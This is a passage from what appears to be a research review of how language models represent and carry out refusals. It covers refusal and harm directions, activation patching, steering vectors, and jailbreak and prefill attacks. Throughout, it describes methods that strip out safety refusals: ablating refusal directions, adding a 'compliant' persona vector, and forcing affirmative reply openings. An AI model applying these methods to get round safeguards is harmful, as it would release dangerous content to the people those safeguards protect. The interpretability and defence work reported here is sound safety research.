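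If refusing and judging are separate, ablating the refusal direction should leave judgements intact. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating it reduced the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604, whereas ablating random directions left it at about 0.747. The Llama result suggests that refusing and judging are less separable in some models than in others, though judging whether an action is wrong differs from judging whether a request is harmful.

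OLMo-3 provides another reason not to equate the refusal direction with harm. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the base model, which has had no safety training, and compared it with the refusal direction in the finished model. The cosine similarity was only 0.155. Noise does not explain the low figure, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

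Directions for moral content changed much less during the same training, with a similarity of 0.757 between the directions before and after. Later training therefore seems to have built most of the refusal direction, instead of reusing a representation of harmful topics that the base model already had. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations in OLMo-3 to test whether the refusal direction takes its input from the harm signal.

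### Jailbroken and fine-tuned models

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, a jailbreak could stop it from refusing without making the request look harmless to it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by measuring whether each activation was closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for accepted harmless ones. For jailbreak prompts, the refusal score was low overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some.

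Zhao and colleagues also examined models further trained to accept harmful instructions. This training reversed the models' behaviour but had little effect on the harmfulness reading. On their project page, they add that the refusal reading also changed little. If so, the refusal reading does not track these models' choices, since they comply while it still indicates refusal. The further training may have changed how the models use the signal rather than the signal itself.

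The researchers turned the harmfulness reading into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its activation lies closer to the harmful group. On prompts that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was correct 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content. All of these prompts were harmful, so the figures are detection rates and do not measure false alarms. The comparison does show that the activations contain information about harm that the model failed to act on.

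The harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so it may partly encode the topic of a request. A direction for harm in general should depend less on whether the examples involve, say, weapons or fraud.

Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks can work in more than one way. They measured three types of successful attack at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions are well separated.

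| Attack | Method | Harmfulness reading before the reply | Refusal reading before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona | High | Low |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in code | Low | Low |

The DAN jailbreak fits Zhao and colleagues' account, since the harm signal remains and the refusal signal disappears. Under the PAIR jailbreak, the refusal direction was active before the reply, yet the model complied, which is a problem for any view that the direction is the decision to refuse. The same pattern held across the layers where the directions separate, so it does not depend on one choice of layer.

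Chua and colleagues then built versions of both directions from the replies, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. The harmfulness version contrasts harmful replies with benign ones. The refusal version contrasts refusals with harmful replies, which the researchers obtained by ablating the prompt-based refusal direction. The model generated these harmful replies itself, but the ablation changed what it would normally say, so they are neither forced text nor ordinary free outputs.

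At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis. At layer 27, the reply-based refusal direction was still aligned with the prompt-based one but was nearly perpendicular to the directions for harm. The alignment between the two refusal directions at layer 27 is the kind of overlap between a and b that the cancellation argument does not rule out.

Two less interesting explanations could account for the overlap. The activation at the end of the prompt is so close to the output that it may already encode the opening words of the refusal. The overlap could also come partly from the method, because ablation removes the prompt-based direction from the activations that produce the harmful replies.

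During successful DAN and PAIR attacks, both reply-based readings rose again while the model was writing harmful text. Chua and colleagues interpret this as recognition that comes too late to change the reply. However, they measured each group at the token where its reading peaked, which favours high values. A refusal signal in the middle of a compliant answer is another case in which the direction does not match the behaviour.

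The researchers used these findings to train models to activate both directions for harmful requests and neither for harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this training reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 15.7%. The refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, was originally 10.9%. It rose to 23.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.5% with the new method.

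Linking the directions thus appears to do more than teach the model to refuse. But the method also penalised changes to the model's replies to benign prompts, which could explain some of the difference in unnecessary refusals. The method helped least against CodeAttack, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. CodeAttack prompts hardly activate either direction, so the training had little signal to strengthen.

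Results for one model may not carry over to another, even if both had the same training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 models of one billion parameters the same safety training and measured how often each failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. These rates correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, and at 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data from different random seeds. An attack that suppresses the refusal direction in one released model might therefore fail, or work differently, in a closely related one.

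### Different directions for different refusals

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. They may lack an ability, such as sending an email, or need information that the user left out. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request in three chat models. They read the activations near the end of the prompt, before the reply, and subtracted the average for benign requests.

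The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals of impossible or incomplete requests.

The directions could have a similarity of about 0.5 without sharing a refusal component. For ten of the 11 directions, the researchers subtracted average activations on benign requests drawn from the same pool. If the averages for two kinds of refused request are as far from each other as each is from the benign average, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The two directions then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5. Evidence that the directions have something in common therefore has to come from their effects on the model.

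Joad and colleagues therefore added each direction on the same 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly 50% of each set. The table shows the refusal percentages for five of the directions, with harmful prompts first and benign second.

| Source of the direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B | Typical style of the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
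| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 | Cites safety, illegality or harm |
| Professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | Gives moral judgements or professional disclaimers |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 | Stresses that the model is not human |
| Unsupported requests | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 | Says the task is impossible |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 | Briefly expresses confusion |

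Most directions made the models refuse almost everything, harmful or not. Joad and colleagues liken them to a single control knob that affects whether the model refuses, while the choice of direction affects how it refuses. At these strengths, most of the rates are near their ceiling, which makes the directions look more alike than they otherwise might. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception and barely changed Qwen's refusal rates. At weaker settings, the researchers found broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and benign prompts, although the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

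The differences in style are evidence about what these vectors contain. Steering with a direction built from requests that treat the model as human leads the model to say it isn't human, even when the new request has nothing to do with that. The vector seems to carry over the usual explanation for one kind of refusal. A decision based on the new request would more likely come with a reason that applies to it.

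The vectors may still share a mechanism for refusing. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama and found a small set of components common to all kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to particular styles or subjects. Steering with the average of the ten components most associated with each kind of refusal also increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. Random components had a much weaker effect.

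Ablating the directions had less uniform effects than adding them. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14.1% of refusals of harmful prompts. In Qwen, it stopped between 0.9% and 73.5%, depending on the direction. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of request stopped 87.1% of these refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma.

These figures are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while refusal rates for other kinds of request stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. In the comparison across all the directions, however, ablating the same direction stopped only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. How necessary any single direction is therefore seems to depend heavily on the test prompts.

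Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradients to search for directions that control refusal, instead of taking differences between average activations, and found several that work independently of one another. A vector that makes a model refuse may therefore act through only one of several mechanisms that produce refusal, and the fact that it works does not show that the model would have used that mechanism without steering.

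## Tracing by patching what the refusal decision reads

A steering vector can push a model into states that it would never reach on its own. Activation patching gives better evidence of how a model normally comes to refuse, because the copied activations come from the model's own run on another request. Reblitz-Richardson used it in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to find which information in a request the refusal decision "reads", meaning that changing the information changes the refusal signal. The refusal direction in this experiment contrasts activations at the end of prompts that the model refused with those at the end of prompts that it answered, so it involves no forced output.

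### Swapping part of one request into another

Interchange patching uses pairs of similarly worded requests that call for opposite moral judgments, like the earlier requests about embezzling an employer's funds and handling them honestly. The model processes both requests, and the researcher replaces activations in one run with those from the other. If h₁ and h₂ are matching activations from the two runs, a partial swap gives

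new h₁ = h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along chosen directions. If P keeps everything, the new activation is simply h₂.

Reblitz-Richardson chose the directions along which morally loaded texts differ most from neutral ones, and called the space they span the moral subspace. As this subspace was widened from 1 direction to 16, Reblitz-Richardson measured the activation's components along the refusal direction and a judgment direction at the last token before the reply. The judgment direction contrasts activations just before the model approves or disapproves of something. Dividing the effect of a partial swap by the effect of a full swap gives the share of the full effect that the chosen directions account for.

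| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The share for judgment kept rising as the subspace widened, while the share for refusal leveled off at three directions. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. A single direction for harm, computed from harmful and harmless requests, accounted for 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as the whole moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on whether a request seems harmful and depends little on the model's wider moral knowledge.

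Seventy-six percent of the causal input to refusal lies outside the 16 moral directions. But the harm direction accounts for only a third of the total input, and roughly two thirds remains unidentified. The rest could include the topic, the phrasing, or aspects of harm that one direction does not capture.

The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. The moral subspace's share was 0.21 larger for judgment than for refusal, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so the difference could be zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling this would take about 140 pairs. The levelling-off is better supported, because it appeared in both the original run and the replication.

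These figures also measure a signal, not the model's replies. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most serious requests in a related test, so there were few refusals to trace. The signal and the replies can be loosely connected, as two ways of ablating the refusal direction show. When Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of one layer so that it could no longer write along the direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero. But removing the direction from the activations after layer 16 raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%. Of 100 requests, 33 changed from answered to refused and 17 from refused to answered, all with coherent replies. Removing random directions changed none. The direction clearly affects the choice, but removing it from the activations does not simply stop the model from refusing.

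Ablating the judgment direction in the same way made the model refuse 12 requests it had previously answered, and did not make it answer any it had previously refused. This seems to conflict with the view that refusal makes little use of moral judgment, although the judgment direction might also contain something closer to refusal itself.

### A narrow channel before the reply

At the last token before the reply, activations vary along surprisingly few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions of variation, then

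participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 15 when variance is spread equally over 15 directions and 1 when it is concentrated in one. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports ratios of 14.7 for OLMo-3, 8.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. In the first three models, the ratios were above 30 at the tokens of the request.

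This narrowness makes it easy to find a low overlap between refusal and moral content. Moral content varies mainly at the tokens of the request, while the refusal direction comes from the last token, so the two would overlap little even if attention heads carried moral information from the request to the last token. In a control on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each moral direction lay in the space spanned by the others. At the last token, the scores were 0.40 to 0.47, where 1 means complete overlap. Random directions with the same pattern of variance as the activations reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile. If a known moral direction can score below a random one, a low score for the refusal direction does not show that refusal is independent of moral content.

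Comparing two directions from this same token avoids that difficulty. In OLMo-3, the refusal and judgment directions had a cosine similarity of 0.10, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.41. This rules out strong alignment, but it does not show that the model actively separates the two directions, as Reblitz-Richardson concludes. If chance similarities are roughly normally distributed around zero, a 95th percentile of 0.41 implies a standard deviation of about 0.21, so more than a third of random pairs would lie within 0.10 of zero. The similarity was 0.08 in Llama, against a 95th percentile of 0.51, and 0.32 in Qwen, against 0.42.

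### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Refusal in Llama seems to depend on broad moral content. At layer 12, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal. This dependence may explain why ablating the refusal direction made Llama worse at moral judgments. At the same layer in OLMo-3, the moral directions accounted for 0.43 of the effect on refusal and 0.53 of the effect on judgment, a much smaller gap than in the main experiment. The gap therefore depends on the layer as well as the model.

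Qwen falls between the two. The moral directions accounted for 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction, so its refusals seem to depend on more than harm. With only 19 pairs, the gap between refusal and judgment was too uncertain to classify (0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25).

The models also differ in how early they commit to refusing. In Llama, swapping out harmful content lowered the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16, whereas in OLMo-3 the same kind of swap still lowered it at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson infers that Llama commits to refusing before layer 16, which is halfway through the network, and before the first word of the reply. Adding harmful content at that layer still raised Llama's refusal signal, though, so the commitment seems to prevent the signal from falling but not from rising.

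For GPT-OSS, the evidence that refusal depends on harm is only a correlation between directions, because Reblitz-Richardson has not run the interchange test on this model. He instead prefilled the model's written reasoning. An argument that a harmless request was dangerous made the model refuse in all 7 cases. A strong argument that a harmful request was acceptable made it comply in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 in a repeat of the test. Reasoning can therefore overturn a refusal in this model, but because Reblitz-Richardson wrote the reasoning, the test does not show how often the model's own reasoning would do so.

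The forced arguments for complying also moved the activation along the refusal direction, towards compliance, but the shift was equally large along about one in five random directions. Forced text changes an activation in many ways at once, so movement along a refusal direction is weak evidence that the text changed a decision.

The claim that refusal depends mainly on harm thus rests on a causal test in one model, OLMo-3.

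### Different vectors, the same circuits

Interchange patching traces what leads to the refusal signal, while Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, trace what happens after a researcher adds a refusal vector. They compared three vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first was the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, read before the reply. They trained the second to make a set of given replies more likely, and the third to favour replies that showed the desired behaviour over those that showed its opposite.

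The researchers trained the last two vectors with teacher forcing, using replies the models had written themselves. They got refusals of harmless questions by telling the model to treat each question as dangerous, and answers to harmful questions by steering the model with the difference-of-means vector. The trained vectors therefore depend partly on the difference-of-means vector, which the researchers compared them with.

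Cheng and colleagues treated each model as a network of connections between its attention and feed-forward blocks. They ran the same text with and without steering and estimated how much each connection's steered activation moved the next word towards the steered reply, averaging over the words of the reply. The most important connections form a circuit. In these two models and Qwen 3 8B, circuits with 8% to 11% of the connections reproduced about 85% of the difference-of-means vector's steering effect.

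The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%.

Most of the numbers in a refusal vector matter little, which helps explain how such different vectors can act alike. When Cheng and colleagues set all but 9 of the 3,072 numbers in Llama's difference-of-means vector to zero, the rate at which the vector got harmful requests answered fell by only about 5% on one benchmark. The numbers that mattered most also overlapped across the three vectors more often than expected by chance.

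Steering could change how much weight attention gives each token or what information the tokens pass on. Freezing the attention weights at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by an average of 8.83%, while freezing the information reduced it by 64%, so the vector works mainly by changing the information. In Gemma, one attention head turned all three vectors into output that favoured words similar to "forbidden", even though one of the vectors did not correspond to any sensible words when read directly.

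Among vectors that already steer well, the route through the later layers seems to depend less on a vector's origin than on the layer where a researcher adds it. But Cheng and colleagues tested only one steering layer per model, so they did not measure how much the layer matters. They also selected vectors that worked, so the result does not show that vectors from any source would work. Wang and colleagues likewise found that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well, but those directions could not reliably control refusal in general contexts.

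The circuits also start at the steering layer, so they leave out whatever would normally produce a refusal before that layer. A vector that captured the model's decision and one that captured a habit of refusing could act through the same later circuit and have the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general reason why behaviour cannot identify a unique vector. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix describing how the later layers respond. If those layers ignore some direction u, then Ju = 0 and

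J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

so v and v + u have the same effect, even though they are different vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested traits such as politeness and sentiment, not refusal. In one case, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 produced similar scores. Vectors that point in such different directions might also score alike because neither had much effect, so that case is weaker support than the algebra.

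### Features upstream of the refusal direction

If the refusal direction depends on the content of a request, changing how the model represents that content in an earlier layer should change the refusal signal in a later one. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) tested this in Gemma-2-2B in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. They measured the refusal signal at layer 15, at the last token of the prompt, and computed its gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5. They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features with directions similar to the gradient.

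They wrote three borderline requests, all of which the model normally answered. For a request to plan a strategy for hugging someone, the leading features concerned sexual content, sexual violence, domination and a verb meaning "pursue". Features that pointed the opposite way concerned friendly gestures, greetings and farewells. The leading features included death and infectious disease for a question about testing a new bacterium, and danger and scams for one about getting paid by a client.

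Adding one of the leading features made the model refuse, usually for a reason that matched the feature. With the infectious disease feature, it refused to explain the experiment, citing a "potentially dangerous pathogen". The researchers changed only the activations of the prompt, not the reply, so it is less likely that the model refused merely because each new activation resembled the middle of a refusal.

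A reader of the post objected that a model may decide to refuse first and then make up a justification, so the stated reason is weak evidence of the cause. The gradient and the steering are better evidence, but they come from three handpicked requests and a layer the researchers chose arbitrarily. Adding a scam feature shows that the feature can cause a refusal, but not that the model relies on it for ordinary requests about scams.

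In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found a similar order by swapping the activations of individual attention heads between ordinary prompts and sensitive ones, which covered topics censored in China and harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, layers 15 and 16 form a signal that the topic is sensitive. A head at layer 17 then helps start a signal towards refusal, and heads in later layers, especially 22 and 23, strengthen it. Disabling the layer-17 head weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B showed the same order at different layers.

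However, no single head determines whether the model refuses. Frank measured how likely the model rated a supplied reply after sensitive prompts and after ordinary ones. Replacing the layer-17 head's activation closed only 1.13% of the gap between the two likelihoods. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 requests after Frank ablated the equivalent head. Intervening on 26 heads across several layers reduced the refusals to 18.

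### A persona that stops refusals

A model can also fail to refuse because of what happens after the refusal signal has formed. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a vector for a "compliant" persona at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. The refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. With the vector added, 56.2% of Llama's replies were neither refusals nor harmful, and such replies were typically incoherent or off topic.

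The persona vector comes from the end of the prompt, before any reply. One set of prompts told the model to give complete answers without refusing, and the other told it to withhold information and, in several cases, to refuse. The vector may therefore represent an instruction not to refuse as much as a persona. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama, so it was not simply that direction reversed.

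Zhong and Li then projected the persona direction out of Llama's activations at different layers.

| Layer of removal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% |
| 22 | 85.9% |
| 24 | 49.8% |

They take the recovery at layers 20 and 22 as evidence that persona controls refusal in a band of late layers. But at layer 20 the removal immediately undoes the addition, so a nearly complete recovery is unsurprising. Removal at layer 18 comes too early to remove a vector added at layer 20. The result at layer 22 is more informative, since removing a random direction there left the refusal rate at 1.6%. By layer 24, the vector had apparently had effects that removing it could not fully reverse.

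Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusals by adding the refusal direction while the persona vector was active. The refusal rate was only 2.6% when they added it at layer 14, 42.8% at layer 22, and 65.5% at both 22 and 24. Adding it at layer 14 may have disrupted the replies in another way, since a safety classifier marked 98.1% of them as unsafe, yet they scored only 0.01 out of 3 for harmful information.

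Some of the order follows from the set-up, because a vector added at layer 20 cannot change what earlier layers computed for the prompt. Any refusal signal in those layers was still there, but it was not enough to make the model refuse. The same may be true of the PAIR jailbreak, under which Llama complied even though its refusal direction was active before the reply.

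## What happens to refusal when the first words of the reply are forced

Forcing the opening words of the reply is one of the simplest ways to stop a chat model from refusing. The attacker sends a harmful request, makes the reply begin with an affirmative phrase, and lets the model continue. Unlike a jailbreak prompt, this doesn't change what the model computes before it replies, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to later ones. Any difference from an ordinary run must therefore come from the forced words, which makes the set-up useful for studying vectors built from forced text.

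### Refusal training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models they came from. On harmful replies, the two models' token probabilities differed clearly for the first few tokens and much less for later ones, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment. As the researchers supplied more tokens of a harmful reply, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

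On 330 harmful instructions, forcing base models to begin their replies with an apology and a refusal reduced harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma 7B. These models had no safety training, so they probably continued the refusal because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why refusal training affects the first tokens most. A simple version of their argument starts from the training loss for one token, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. Training raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, then 1 − p is 0.98. If a later word already has a probability of 0.95, then 1 − p is only 0.05, so training has little effect on it.

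The proof assumes that p, the token's probability, is close to 1 for later tokens. In two Llama base models, the average probability rose after the first few tokens for both refusals and harmful replies, but only to around 0.5, where the force is still half its maximum. The argument therefore explains a bias towards early tokens better than it explains a complete lack of learning at later ones.

### Compliance beside a strong harm reading

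A model might comply after a forced opening because it never detected that the request was harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with a probe trained to separate harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the prompt. The forced opening was the same short affirmative phrase each time.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, ordinary reply | Harmful requests refused, forced opening |
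|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average harm score out of 1 was 0.975 for requests the model complied with, 0.966 for requests it refused, and 0.055 for harmless requests. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the requests it complied with scored 0.96.

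The attack could not have changed these scores, because the probe reads a token that comes before the forced words. The comparison between 0.975 and 0.966 also means little. The model refused almost no requests under the attack, so Kwon took the "refused" group from ordinary runs, and the two groups contain largely the same requests. Kwon did find that the model can comply with a request even when the probe gives a strong harm reading.

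The model really did comply. Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could count an evasive reply as a harmful one. But in a sample of 50 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 contained no refusal, and 45 of those were coherent and harmful.

A milder opening constrained the model less. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29, and the harm score predicted which it would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. The harm judgment therefore seems to have some influence on refusal when the forced words do not determine the reply, though the sample is small and the requests also varied in topic and severity.

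Because both groups were harmful and had the same forced opening, Kwon could look for a direction that tracks the choice to refuse or accept. The difference of means between refused and accepted requests was almost perpendicular to the harm direction. It predicted the choice with an AUROC of only 0.65, and the best such direction at any layer and any of the first four generated positions reached 0.73. Adding the difference direction under the full attack restored at most 7% of refusals. It is not a decision vector by the definition used here, even though the examples came from the model's own choices and were better matched in harmfulness than most.

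A linear probe trained on the same kind of activations reached about 0.85. Kwon concludes that the model spreads the decision over many directions, but a linear probe also uses a single direction, given by its weights. The result shows that the difference of means was a poor choice of direction, and the steering test did not include the probe's direction.

### Restoring refusal during the reply

To test whether the harm signal can still cause a refusal once the reply has begun, Kwon added the harm direction at the forced phrase and the tokens after it. With the vector added at layer 12, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 48% of harmful requests. Random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the harm direction, produced an average refusal rate of 14%, though the rates for individual vectors ranged from 0% to 60%. When Kwon computed the harm direction from separate requests, the figures were 42% and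 13%.

The position mattered more than the total amount added. Kwon divided a window of the forced phrase and 18 generated tokens into halves.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Start of the reply only | 9% |
| Whole window, at half strength | 0% |

Intervening in the second half also leaves little text in which a refusal could appear, so the length of the window may explain some of the difference between the halves. Adding the direction only at generated tokens restored at most 3% of refusals, compared with 57% when Kwon also added it to the forced phrase. The effective place to intervene was therefore the forced text, and intervening on the next few tokens as well strengthened the effect.

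Kwon also averaged Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations over the early tokens of its refusals in ordinary runs, then subtracted the average over the same positions under the attack. Adding the resulting vector during the attack on 100 new requests raised refusals from about 0% to 74%, while adding a random vector of the same length restored none. In Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69% with the equivalent vector and 2% with a random one.

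Kwon also tried a more drastic intervention, replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average activation for harmful requests. Refusals returned to 100%, but they also did so with the average for harmless requests. The first result is therefore not strong evidence that the intervention restored the model's judgment of harm. Putting almost any end-of-prompt state at that position seems to interrupt the forced continuation, after which the model defaults to refusing.

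### What the transplanted vector contains

The toy model from the first section shows why the 74% result bears on forced-output vectors. For a harmful request, the inclination D is +1 in both runs, while T is +1 in the ordinary refusal and −1 under the attack. Subtracting the attacked run from the ordinary one cancels the inherited decision, *a*, just as subtracting a forced acceptance from a forced refusal does. The resulting vector is 2b + 2c, which reflects the written refusal and its fit with the inclination. This vector still controls refusal much better than the harm direction does, so a vector can lack the inherited decision and still change what the model does, including whether it gives harmful information.

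Kwon applied the vector to harmless requests with the same forced opening, and refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. If the vector only promoted refusal words, it should have made the model refuse these requests too. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the vector makes the model's state resemble the middle of a refusal and the model continues accordingly.

A vector can be selective in this way without itself containing a judgment of harm. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are −2 for a harmful request under the attack and −6 for a harmless one, and the vector adds 3 to both. The probability of refusing rises from 12% to 73% for the harmful request and from 0.2% to 5% for the harmless one. "Only wording" is too simple a description of such a vector, because its effect depends on a judgment the model made from the prompt before the wording appeared.

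A written decision can also affect the reply that follows, even when the model did not make that decision itself. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tests a safety system that makes a model write an assessment and then a decision before replying. It reports that replacing the decision with forced text made replies safer or less safe, depending on the replacement.

### The pull of the forced words

The forced phrase might suppress a safety mechanism, or it might only start the reply in a direction that any language model would continue. To distinguish between these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from early generated tokens to the forced phrase in every layer and head.

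When Kwon blocked attention early in the reply in Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. As a control, Kwon blocked the same total amount of attention to other tokens in the prompt, and the model refused 1% of harmful requests. Blocking attention only in the later part of the reply left refusals at 4%.

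Even a complete block cannot remove all of the forced phrase's influence. The model computes its first generated token from the activation at the last forced token, so the phrase still affects that first generated token, which later tokens can attend to. This may be one reason the model still complied with most of the requests.

Kwon tested the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusal mechanism to suppress. Its rate of harmful content fell from 64% to 25% when Kwon blocked early attention to the forced phrase, and stayed at 64% in the control. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the rate fell from 68% to 30%, with 66% in the control. Kwon concludes from these results that the forced phrase acts mostly through ordinary continuation of text. Qi and colleagues had already shown that base models also continue a forced refusal.

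Safety training did have some effect. When blocking attention made the compliant continuation less likely, refusal words gained probability equal to 24% of that loss in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon could not tell whether this was a suppressed mechanism recovering or a learned fallback.

The fallback also varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention did not increase the refusal rate, which was 20% with the block and 24% without it. But the block eliminated harmful instructions, which appeared in 23% of control replies, so counting only refusal phrases would have missed its effect.

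### Reading a forced token

Kwon measured how far the model's activation at the start of the reply lay along the harm direction. The value was 2.80 in ordinary runs and 0.22 under the attack, which forced the opening words. A forced opening that was cheerful but not affirmative lowered it further, to −0.82, even though the requests were still harmful. The activation at that token largely reflected the forced words, so a low value there does not show that the model's assessment of the request has changed.

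Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found a similar contrast between tokens. They cut off harmful and harmless replies at various points and inserted the marker that normally introduces the assistant's turn. A linear probe on the marker's activation separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes on the last token of the reply were substantially less accurate.

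Inserting the marker also brought refusals back in most well-aligned models after hundreds of tokens of harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of requests after a forced opening of 100 tokens, but with the marker it refused more than 95%, even after 500 tokens. The information needed to judge the reply was therefore still available. But the model may have made a new judgment at the marker, because at that position it can attend to the whole harmful reply as well as the request.

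The weak readings at reply tokens can be reconciled with the finding of Chua and colleagues that models recognise harmful content while writing it. Chua and colleagues used the token where each group's reading peaked, while Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used the last token. A signal that is strong at some tokens and weak at others would produce both results.

A forced opening also differs from an instruction about the form of the answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, either in open form or as multiple choice to be answered with a letter. For open questions that the model usually refused, activations near the end of the prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with a refusal direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity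 was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. They built the refusal direction from prompts the model had refused and prompts it had answered, with no forced text.

Unlike a forced opening, an instruction to answer with a letter comes before the reply, so it can lower the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. A lower signal alone might only reflect the different format. But ablating ten attention heads that promote answer letters raised the probability of a word that begins refusals from under 1% to about 5%, which suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. Both the drop in the signal and the effect of ablation were weaker in Qwen3-8B. A vector built from answer letters may therefore start from a state in which the model is less inclined to refuse than it would be if it answered the same question in free text.

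### Training harm and refusal to stay linked

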